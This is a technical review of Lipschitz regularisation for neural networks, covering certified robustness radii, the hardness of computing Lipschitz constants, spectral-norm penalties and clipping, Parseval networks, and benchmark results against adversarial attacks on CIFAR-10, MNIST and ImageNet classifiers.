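# Lipschitz Regularisation of Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness

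## Lipschitz constants, margins and adversarial examples

Lipschitz regularisation is a group of methods for training a neural network so that small changes in its input cannot cause large changes in its output. These methods limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that the output never moves by more than L times the distance the input moves. Researchers use them to stabilise generative models and to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a network answer wrongly. A small enough constant provably rules out such inputs, but it is difficult to make the constant that small without ruining the network's accuracy, and difficult to determine what the constant is.

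### Adversarial examples and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They made AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich". The change averaged 0.0065 per pixel value (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none. A network's typical response to a disturbance is therefore a poor guide to its worst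 response, which is what the Lipschitz constant describes.

Most papers measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every value by the full limit at once. Certain limits have become customary. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) collects test settings from other researchers' work. Among these, the ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The ℓ2 limits are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

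Perturbation sizes measured in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A guarantee against every ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 2.3/255.

### The constant and the steepest slope

For a function f, with a norm chosen for the input and another for the output, the (global) Lipschitz constant is

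L = the supremum, over all pairs x ≠ y, of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖.

The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with x and y restricted to a region, usually a ball of stated radius around one input. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, include both norms in their notation, which is good practice because a Lipschitz constant is fully specified only when its norms and region are given.

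For a differentiable function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the gradient, measured in the dual of the input norm. This equivalent definition involves one point at a time, whereas the original involves all pairs of points, which nobody can check. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v with norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who may move every coordinate by the same amount will move each one in whichever direction helps.

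The proof first bounds the change in f along the straight line from x to y. Each short piece of the line contributes at most its length times the dual norm of the gradient there, so the total change is at most the largest gradient norm times ‖y − x‖. This bound requires the line to stay inside the region, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the equality for convex domains. A ball is convex, so the equality also holds in the local case. No smaller constant would work, because at a point where the gradient norm is largest, or arbitrarily close to largest, a tiny step in the direction v that attains the dual norm changes the output at that rate. For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, replaces the gradient. In ℓ2 its size is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch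 a vector.

The dual norm also clarifies an early explanation of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. Small weights can have a large combined effect when a linear function has many inputs. With 3,072 inputs and weights that average 0.01 in absolute value, changing every input by 8/255, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the output by almost 1.

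Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, the function max(0, t), which has no derivative at zero. This is a minor problem, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, and Jordan and Dimakis proved the slope formula for functions with kinks by using limits of nearby Jacobians. They also found that software can compute the wrong slope where a ReLU's input is zero. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to zero and so returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. They proved that this error occurs only for a vanishingly small set of network weights.

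### From a slope to a guarantee

A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Write z_c for the logit of the correct class c. The margin at an input x is

g(x) = z_c(x) − (the highest logit of any other class),

and the prediction is right as long as g is positive. Suppose g(x) = m > 0 and g has Lipschitz constant L. Add a perturbation δ. By the definition of L, the margin cannot move by more than L‖δ‖, so

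g(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the prediction, whatever attack produced it. This makes m/L a certified radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw this as a cone. Near x, the graph of g must stay between two lines of slope +L and −L that pass through its point at x, so it cannot reach zero at a distance less than m/L. They treat each rival class j separately, dividing the lead over that class by the Lipschitz constant of z_c − z_j and keeping the smallest result, which can only improve the radius.

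The argument depends only on the function's behaviour within the perturbation's reach, so a local Lipschitz constant is enough. If L holds only within distance R of x, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and R. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved this version and chose R to maximise the radius, since a larger R raises the upper limit but may also increase L. They preferred a local constant because an ideal classifier is nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and the global constant depends only on the transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds on L were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and the guarantee is exact.

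Very often L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, measured in ℓ2, rather than of the margin. A perturbation δ then moves the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖. If it lowers the correct logit by a and raises a rival by b, then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)², so the margin shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, with the worst case at a = b. The certified radius is therefore m/(√2·L), as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also give a variant that is often sharper, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

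### Multiplying the layers, and a small example

All of this supposes that somebody knows L. Szegedy and colleagues supplied the first practical answer in the same 2013 paper. A network is a chain of layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W has its spectral norm ‖W‖ as its constant, a constant shift has no effect on distances, and the ReLU never increases them. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For AlexNet they listed norms between 2.75 and 11 for eight layers, and those eight numbers multiply to roughly 790,000. They were careful about what this meant: a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, while a small one excludes them. (Small, that is, in comparison with the margin. Dividing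 every logit by a thousand shrinks both and protects nothing.)

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two logits, with W₁ = diag(3, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 3). The first layer triples the first coordinate, the second layer triples the second, and the logits are

z₁ = 3·ReLU(x₁) and z₂ = 3·ReLU(x₂).

Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so the Jacobian is diag(3, 3), diag(3, 0), diag(0, 3) or zero, and its spectral norm is at most 3. The true Lipschitz constant is 3, a third of the bound, because no input direction is tripled twice.

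For the input x = (2, −0.2), the logits are 6 and 0, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 6. The product bound certifies a radius of 6/(9√2), about 0.47, and the true Lipschitz constant certifies 6/(3√2), about 1.41. The nearest point at which the two logits tie is (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of about 1.56. The certified radius is therefore about 91% of this distance with the true constant and about 30% with the product bound.

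The ℓ∞ version works the same way. The margin's steepest gradient is (3, −3), which has an ℓ1 norm of 6, so the certified radius is 6/6 = 1. The actual distance is 1.1.

### Why nobody simply computes the constant

The by-hand method was to try every pattern of units on and off, and n hidden units can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns. Switching on one unit may lengthen or shorten the combined effect of the others, so the units cannot be settled one by one. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard already for two-layer ReLU networks. They built weight matrices for which the squared norm of the Jacobian is a convex quadratic function of the on/off switches, and maximising such a function over a cube is a known NP-hard problem. A fast general method for Lipschitz constants would therefore give a fast method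 for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists think possible. Even approximating the constant is hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer for the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the two-layer result to every ℓp norm and showed that a low input dimension d does not make the problem easy. Going through the network's linear pieces one at a time, which takes time that grows like the width raised to a power proportional to d, is essentially the best possible method. These results all concern the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis also compute exact constants for small networks, and the theorems do not rule out building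 a network whose constant is known in advance.

The product of the layers' norms is quick to compute but is a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which is ordinarily not the case. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised network in which each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random. Even when the units between layers switch on and off in the most favourable way, only a fraction 1/π of the stretch passes from one layer to the next, so the product is too large by a factor of about 100 for five layers. The product also ignores the fact that some units cannot be on together. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but its two layers each have norm √2, so the product is 2. These losses compound with depth. For small networks with two inputs,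 where a grid search comes close to the true constant, Scaman and Virmaux found a product of 33 against a searched value of 6.6 at four layers, and 19,248 against 17 at ten.

Tsuzuku and colleagues examined the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation an attack could find in a larger network. They estimated that replacing the computed bound with the true global Lipschitz constant would enlarge the certified radius 39.9 times, and that using the local constant instead would enlarge it another 1.13 times. The smallest perturbation found by an attack was a further 1.82 times larger. They estimated the true constants by searching for the steepest slopes, so 39.9 is probably too high, but most of the gap still came from the computed bound. In a network they had trained to keep this bound low, the first factor was 1.42, so the bound's looseness depends on the weights as well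 as the formula.

An upper bound on L, however loose, gives a valid certificate, because dividing the margin by an overestimate only makes the radius smaller than necessary. A slope found by sampling or searching is a lower bound on L. It can disprove a claim that L is smaller, but dividing the margin by it certifies nothing. In the example, the margin's gradient at (2, −0.2) is (3, 0), with length 3, and it is the same at every nearby point with a negative second coordinate. Sampling only those points would give a radius of 6/3 = 2, but the tie at (0.9, 0.9) is only 1.56 away. A few more samples would catch this error in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions the steep region may occupy so little of the ball that random points never land in it. A statistical estimate, such as the CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues, estimates the maximum slope by extrapolating from sampled slopes. The estimate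 may be too high or too low, so it supports no certificate, however accurate it is on average. This report uses "empirical Lipschitz constant" for any value found by sampling or searching for steep slopes at or near data points.

### Training and testing with attacks

The main alternative to smoothness as a defence is adversarial training, which is not designed to bound L. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate it as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They seek the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. They approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the input, then repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves the result back within that distance if necessary.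 For ℓ∞ attacks, each step adds or subtracts a fixed amount from every pixel value, according to the sign of the gradient. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

PGD is also used to measure robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation size. A weak attack overstates the network's robustness, and this can easily happen by accident. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Very large logits alone can cause this, because the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero.

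Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make overestimates of robustness rarer. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

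Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe, because an untried attack might succeed where the tried ones failed. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size, is a lower bound. For the best MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, the proved lower bound was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true share lies between those figures.

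## Shrinking the norms of layers

Keeping each layer's spectral norm small during training is an obvious way to lower the product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Four groups published methods for doing this in 2017 and 2018. These methods tend to improve accuracy on ordinary test images. The evidence that they also make a network harder to attack is much weaker, and the results of a later test on four architectures mostly contradicted this claim.

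### Penalties, caps and orthogonal rows

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ σ(W)² to the training loss, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W and the sum runs over the layers. The spectral norm is the largest of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of all the weights, which equals the sum of the squares of all the singular values. It therefore shrinks a layer in every direction and may destroy information about the input, while the spectral penalty acts only on the direction the layer stretches most.

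The penalty uses σ(W) at every training step, and calculating it exactly would be slow. Power iteration quickly gives a good estimate. It starts with any vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most.

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236. Starting with v = (1, 0) gives Wv = (3, 4), so the first estimate of the norm is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), which has the same direction as (5, 4). W stretches vectors in that direction by a factor of 6.672, which is the second estimate. The next round gives the direction (41, 40) and an estimate of 6.7078. The directions converge to (1, 1), and each round cuts the error in direction by a factor of 9, the square of the ratio between the two singular values. Convergence would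 be slow if the two values were nearly equal. Yoshida and Miyato found one round per training step sufficient, because the weights change little between steps and each round can start from the last vector.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, cap each layer's norm at λ instead of penalising it. After each training step they compute every layer's norm and, if it exceeds λ, multiply the whole matrix by λ/‖W‖. A plain chain of d layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ. The method also works with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, which are the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values. For the spectral norm, Gouk and colleagues point out that power iteration that has not converged always gives too small a value, since no vector stretches by more than σ(W). A slight underestimate makes little difference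 to regularisation, but it would invalidate a certificate.

Rescaling lowers every singular value, including those already below the cap. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) instead clips the singular values, lowering only those above the cap. With a cap of 2, rescaling turns diag(3, 1) into diag(2, 0.67), whereas clipping turns it into diag(2, 1).

The earliest of the four with a robustness claim was the Parseval network, which Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, designed specifically against adversarial examples. They keep the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1, which makes all the singular values close to 1. After each ordinary training step they apply a small correction,

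W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), so values above 1 fall and values below 1 rise. With β = 0.0003, which Cisse and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. Each correction is tiny, but training applies tens of thousands of them. Parseval networks also change the shortcut connections of residual networks, where a block adds its input x to its output f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2. Parseval networks instead use a weighted average of x and f(x), which keeps the constant at 1 or below.

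These methods often improved ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the test error of Sedghi and colleagues' residual network from 6.2% to 5.3%, and Gouk and colleagues' ℓ2 cap raised the accuracy of a 19-layer network from 90.4% to 92.6%.

### The norm of a convolution

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which are awkward to regularise. A convolution applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. Written as a matrix, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. To avoid this matrix, Yoshida and Miyato reshaped the kernel into a smaller one and penalised its spectral norm. For a layer with *a* input channels, *b* output channels and a *k* × *k* kernel, the smaller matrix has *b* rows and *ak*² columns.

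The reshaped matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image. It leaves out the overlap between neighbouring patches, which makes one input value affect several outputs. For example, a one-dimensional convolution with the kernel (1, 1, 1) replaces each value by the sum of itself and its two neighbours. Its reshaped kernel is a single row with norm √3 ≈ 1.73. But a constant signal comes out three times as large (ignoring the edges), so the layer's norm is 3.

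The kernel (0, 1, 0) copies its input, and here both norms are 1. In general, if a layer moves its kernel one position at a time, its true norm is at least the reshaped norm, because an input that is zero outside one patch can already achieve the reshaped norm. For a kernel of width w, the true norm is at most √w times the reshaped norm, because each input value appears in at most w patches. Cisse and colleagues derived this upper limit and divided their convolutions by √w to be safe. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each input value appears in up to nine patches, so the factor is 3, and a penalty that brings the reshaped norm down to 1 could leave the layer with a true norm anywhere from 1 to 3.

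Gouk and colleagues compute the true value by running power iteration through the layer itself, with a convolution in place of W and a transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ. This accounts for padding and stride (the number of positions the kernel moves at a time). Sedghi and colleagues use the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges and the stride is 1, the transform splits W into one small matrix per frequency, and the singular values of these matrices together are those of the layer. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1) on a ring of four positions has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1.

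A layer's singular values cannot be changed freely, even when they are known. Clipping this example at 1.5 changes its singular values to 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. Transforming back gives the weights 0.625, 0.625 and 0.625, plus a fourth weight of −0.375 at the opposite side of the ring. A kernel of width 3 has no place for the fourth weight, and without it the norm is 1.875 instead of 1.5. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) gives the simpler case of a 1 × 1 kernel with one channel, which multiplies everything by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and cannot be lowered separately. The paper concludes that earlier clipping methods were incorrect for many convolutions, and it offers one that reaches the requested norm by repeatedly adjusting the kernel along the direction that the layer stretches most.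 In the older experiments, a layer's actual norm may therefore be higher than the "clipping value" set in the algorithm.

### The first attack results

Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the sign of the gradient. They measured the ℓ2 length of each perturbation relative to that of the image, in decibels. A perturbation is 1% as long as the image at 40 decibels and about 2.2% as long at 33 decibels.

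On CIFAR-10, at 40 decibels, the Parseval network was 81.8% accurate, against 76.6% for an ordinary network with weight decay and other standard regularisers. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 55.4% and 44.6%. The advantage was less reliable against larger perturbations. At 33 decibels on CIFAR-10, it shrank to two points, and a version with orthonormal rows but ordinary shortcuts did worse than the ordinary network, with 61.4% against 67.2%. When both CIFAR-100 networks also had adversarial training, the Parseval network was more accurate at 40 decibels but less accurate at 33, with 39.6% against 51.8%.

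These tests provide little evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, since a one-step attack misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that Parseval networks are more robust than ordinary ones, but omits the cases in which they were not.

### Four architectures under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang (2020) ran a much harder test in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, training four networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, a plain stack of convolutions; ResNet-18, which has shortcuts; and two later designs, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. They regularised each with weight decay, the singular value clipping of Sedghi and colleagues, or their own method, norm decay.

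Norm decay adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers, multiplied by a strength β, to the loss. Its advantage is speed, since both norms can be computed directly from the kernel weights. The ℓ∞ norm of a convolution is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any one output channel, and the ℓ1 norm has a similar formula that accounts for stride and padding. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 256 input and 512 output channels, computing the ℓ∞ norm a hundred times took 0.009 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for power iteration and 490 seconds for the Fourier method.

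All the regularised networks had a robust accuracy of practically zero at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and also at 4/255. Liang and Huang had to reduce the limit to 1/255, a single brightness step, to see any differences. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit, in per cent. The middle columns show the strongest setting of each method in their main comparison, and the last column shows the best of the milder settings.

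| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay, 10⁻² | ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² | Clipping at 0.5 | Best milder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 48.8 | 62.5 (ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻³) |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 43.2 (clipping at 1.5) |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 38.2 (ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻⁴) |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 27.7 | 34.3 (ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻⁵) |

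All sixteen strong settings gave lower robust accuracy than no regularisation, and a loss of clean accuracy does not explain the drop. On ResNet-18, strong weight decay raised clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 37.0% to 28.2%. Strong ℓ∞ norm decay left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.0% but lowered robust accuracy to 20.0%.

Of the 48 milder combinations of network and setting, 22 beat the unregularised network, though none of these were for RegNetX-200MF. Most of the gains were under three points. Liang and Huang give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so the small gains may be noise. The 43.2% for ResNet-18 with clipping at 1.5 is less likely to be noise, because clipping at 1.0 and 2.0 also helped.

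Robustness also does not change smoothly with the norm. Their appendix adds an even stronger setting for each method. Weight decay at 10⁻¹ ruined all four networks, but clipping at 0.1 gave ResNet-18 44.1% robust accuracy, its highest in any setting, with 91.9% clean accuracy.

Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. This layer divides each channel by its standard deviation, measured on training data, and then multiplies it by a learned factor γ. If a convolution comes just before it and all the kernel's weights shrink by a factor of ten, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. The convolution's norm has fallen, but the normalisation layer's norm, which is the largest value of γ divided by the standard deviation, has risen to match. Liang and Huang saw the norms of these layers explode in some runs. They repeated the norm decay experiments with those norms capped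 at 5, and the pattern was much the same. VGG-11 reached 64.9% at best and ResNet-18 39.6%, while neither of the other two networks improved on its unregularised version.

Even that cap is loose, because ResNet-18 has 17 normalisation layers along its main path, and 5¹⁷ is about 760 billion. So the experiment is good evidence about norm regularisation as people use it, which lowers some norms moderately, but it has little bearing on networks whose whole Lipschitz constant is provably small. Liang and Huang attacked one published network of that kind, built from orthogonal convolutions. It had 72.2% clean accuracy and 8.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, when the best defences reached about 59.5% robust accuracy. This is poor, but better than the near-zero robust accuracy of all the norm-regularised networks.

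The choice of methods also limits Liang and Huang's conclusion. They left out Parseval networks and the method of Gouk and colleagues, on the grounds that these may not control a convolution's true norm. This seems too harsh for the ℓ2 version of Gouk and colleagues' method, which runs power iteration through the actual layer. Liang and Huang did include clipping, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues later found that kind of clipping to be incorrect for many layers. They report better robustness with their corrected version than with earlier methods, so some of the weak results for clipping may come from the incorrect algorithm.

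### Two gaps in the argument

Liang and Huang also tested whether networks that were already robust had small layer norms. They trained the same four architectures with PGD adversarial training and two of its variants, ALP and TRADES, and computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer. The adversarially trained networks had norms about as large as those of the undefended networks, and clearly larger in some architectures, including SENet-18. The more vulnerable networks therefore often had the smaller norms.

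The usual argument for small norms is that large layer norms give a large global Lipschitz constant, this gives large local constants around the data, and the output then changes fast enough near an image to change the prediction. Liang and Huang prove, with a construction for each, that the first two steps can fail.

They examine the step from layer norms to the global constant using a ReLU network with diagonal weight matrices, where two successive layers have no nonzero positions in common. With W₁ = diag(1000, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1000), for example, the first layer discards the second coordinate and the second layer discards the first. Both norms are 1000, and could be made arbitrarily large, yet the output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. This is the most extreme form of the misalignment between layers that Scaman and Virmaux analysed. The construction shows that layer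 norms alone put no lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, although a network with a constant output is useless in practice.

Going from the global constant to the local ones takes more work. Suppose that images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, which Liang and Huang take to be true of ordinary image data for any reasonable attack size ε. Then if every possible image is surrounded by a ball of radius ε, the balls of one class never touch those of another. A function that equals 1 on all the balls of class 1, 2 on those of class 2, and so on, is therefore continuous on the region the balls cover. By the universal approximation theorem, some neural network stays within 0.1 of this function throughout that region. Rounding the network's output to the nearest whole number gives the right class throughout every ball, so its robust accuracy is 100%.

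We can now add two cubes, far from all the images and separated by a narrow gap, and require the function to be −1.1 on one and 0.1 on the other. A network that stays within 0.1 of these values must rise by at least 1 across the gap. As the gap narrows, the slope there grows without limit, so the network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant and still be perfectly robust on the images.

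This is an existence proof and does not describe the networks that training finds. The certified radius m/L also remains valid. But the proof shows that a large Lipschitz constant does not imply a vulnerable network, so the global constant alone is not enough to judge a network's robustness.

It is less clear why strong regularisation should do harm. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights must become less smooth near the data to keep its accuracy, but they did not measure local slopes to check this. Another possibility is that the penalties reduced the margins more than the slopes.

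### Adding a norm penalty to adversarial training

Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, found that norm penalties helped, but in a different setting. They trained networks on PGD examples and penalised the sum of the logarithms of the layers' norms, which is the logarithm of the product bound. They included the batch normalisation layers in the penalty, which discouraged the networks from offsetting smaller norms elsewhere with larger ones in those layers, as the networks in Liang and Huang's experiments had done.

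They derived a new upper bound on the spectral norm for the convolutions. They treat the kernel as a sum of waves and search a 10 × 10 grid of frequencies for the combination at which the sum is largest, which takes about half a millisecond. The true maximum can lie between grid points, so the computed value can fall slightly below the exact norm and is then not an upper bound. It averaged 98% to 99% of the exact norm on 20 kernels from a trained network, a shortfall that is harmless for a penalty.

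The main CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were as follows. The ℓ2 attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which uses an optimiser to find a small perturbation that changes the label.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial with norm penalty | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |

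The penalty added about 3 points of accuracy against the attack used in training and 10 points against the larger ℓ2 attack, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The larger gain against the ℓ2 attack makes sense, since the adversarial training was against ℓ∞ perturbations and the penalty limits ℓ2 slopes. On ImageNet the gains in robustness were smaller, but clean accuracy also rose, from 50.9% to 51.9%. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to 12.3% under PGD at 8/255, and from 9.9% to 12.9% under the ℓ2 attack of size 3.

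Araujo and colleagues tested carefully on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, but they did not use AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues by 3 points, which is as large as the penalty's whole gain against PGD here. The ℓ2 gains are large enough that a similar drop would not eliminate them.

These results do not contradict those of Liang and Huang. Liang and Huang trained their networks only on ordinary images, so the norm penalty had to supply all the robustness, and it did not. Araujo and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, which already force the network to be stable around the training images. They tried the penalty to see whether it would help that stability carry over to new images, since adversarially trained networks are often far more robust on their training images than on test images.

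One of their measurements, the norm of the network's Jacobian at the CIFAR-10 test images, does bear on Liang and Huang's explanation. The penalty made the gradients more concentrated, with or without adversarial training, which they take as a sign that penalising the layers smooths the network as a whole. If so, smaller norms do not inevitably make a network less smooth near the data, although the penalty and the architecture differed from those Liang and Huang tested.

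Separating the effect of a norm penalty from that of adversarial training would require training the same networks with each, both and neither, then running AutoAttack on all four versions. The 2017 Parseval experiments used this design, but with the one-step attack. At the largest perturbation, adding the Parseval constraints lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks by 12 points. Araujo and colleagues, using a different penalty and stronger attacks, found gains of 1.6 to 4.3 points on the same dataset.

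## Networks whose Lipschitz constant is bounded by design

A norm penalty lowers a network's Lipschitz bound but does not control its margins, so the certified radius may not grow. Some researchers have added the certified radius to the training loss, while others have redesigned the layers so that the network's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. Both approaches give a proof of robustness for each image, and most work since 2018 has tried to reduce the accompanying loss of accuracy.

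### Putting the radius into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-margin training, in which the user chooses a radius c. Each training step computes an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant, adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one, and computes the loss from the altered logits. The correct class keeps the highest score only if its margin exceeds √2·c·L, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius of more than c. L is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can meet this condition by widening the margin or lowering L.

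The two-unit network from the first section gave logits of 6 and 0 at the input (2, −0.2). Its true constant is 3 and its product bound is 9. With c = 1 and the true constant, the second logit rises to 4.24 and the prediction still counts as correct. With the product bound, it rises to 12.73 and the prediction counts as a mistake in the loss, although it is correct and safe. A loose bound therefore affects what the network learns as well as the final certificate.

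On MNIST, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network (0.97). Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method. The table gives accuracy in per cent by ℓ2 perturbation size.

| Training | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
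|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The two norm-based methods did no better than weight decay, which agrees with the later results of Liang and Huang. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute their own method's advantage to its enlarging the margins and to its bound including the batch normalisation layers. Their network's median certified radius was only about 0.03, although more than half of the images survived the attack at 0.5. The attack had no random restarts, so a stronger one would probably have narrowed this gap.

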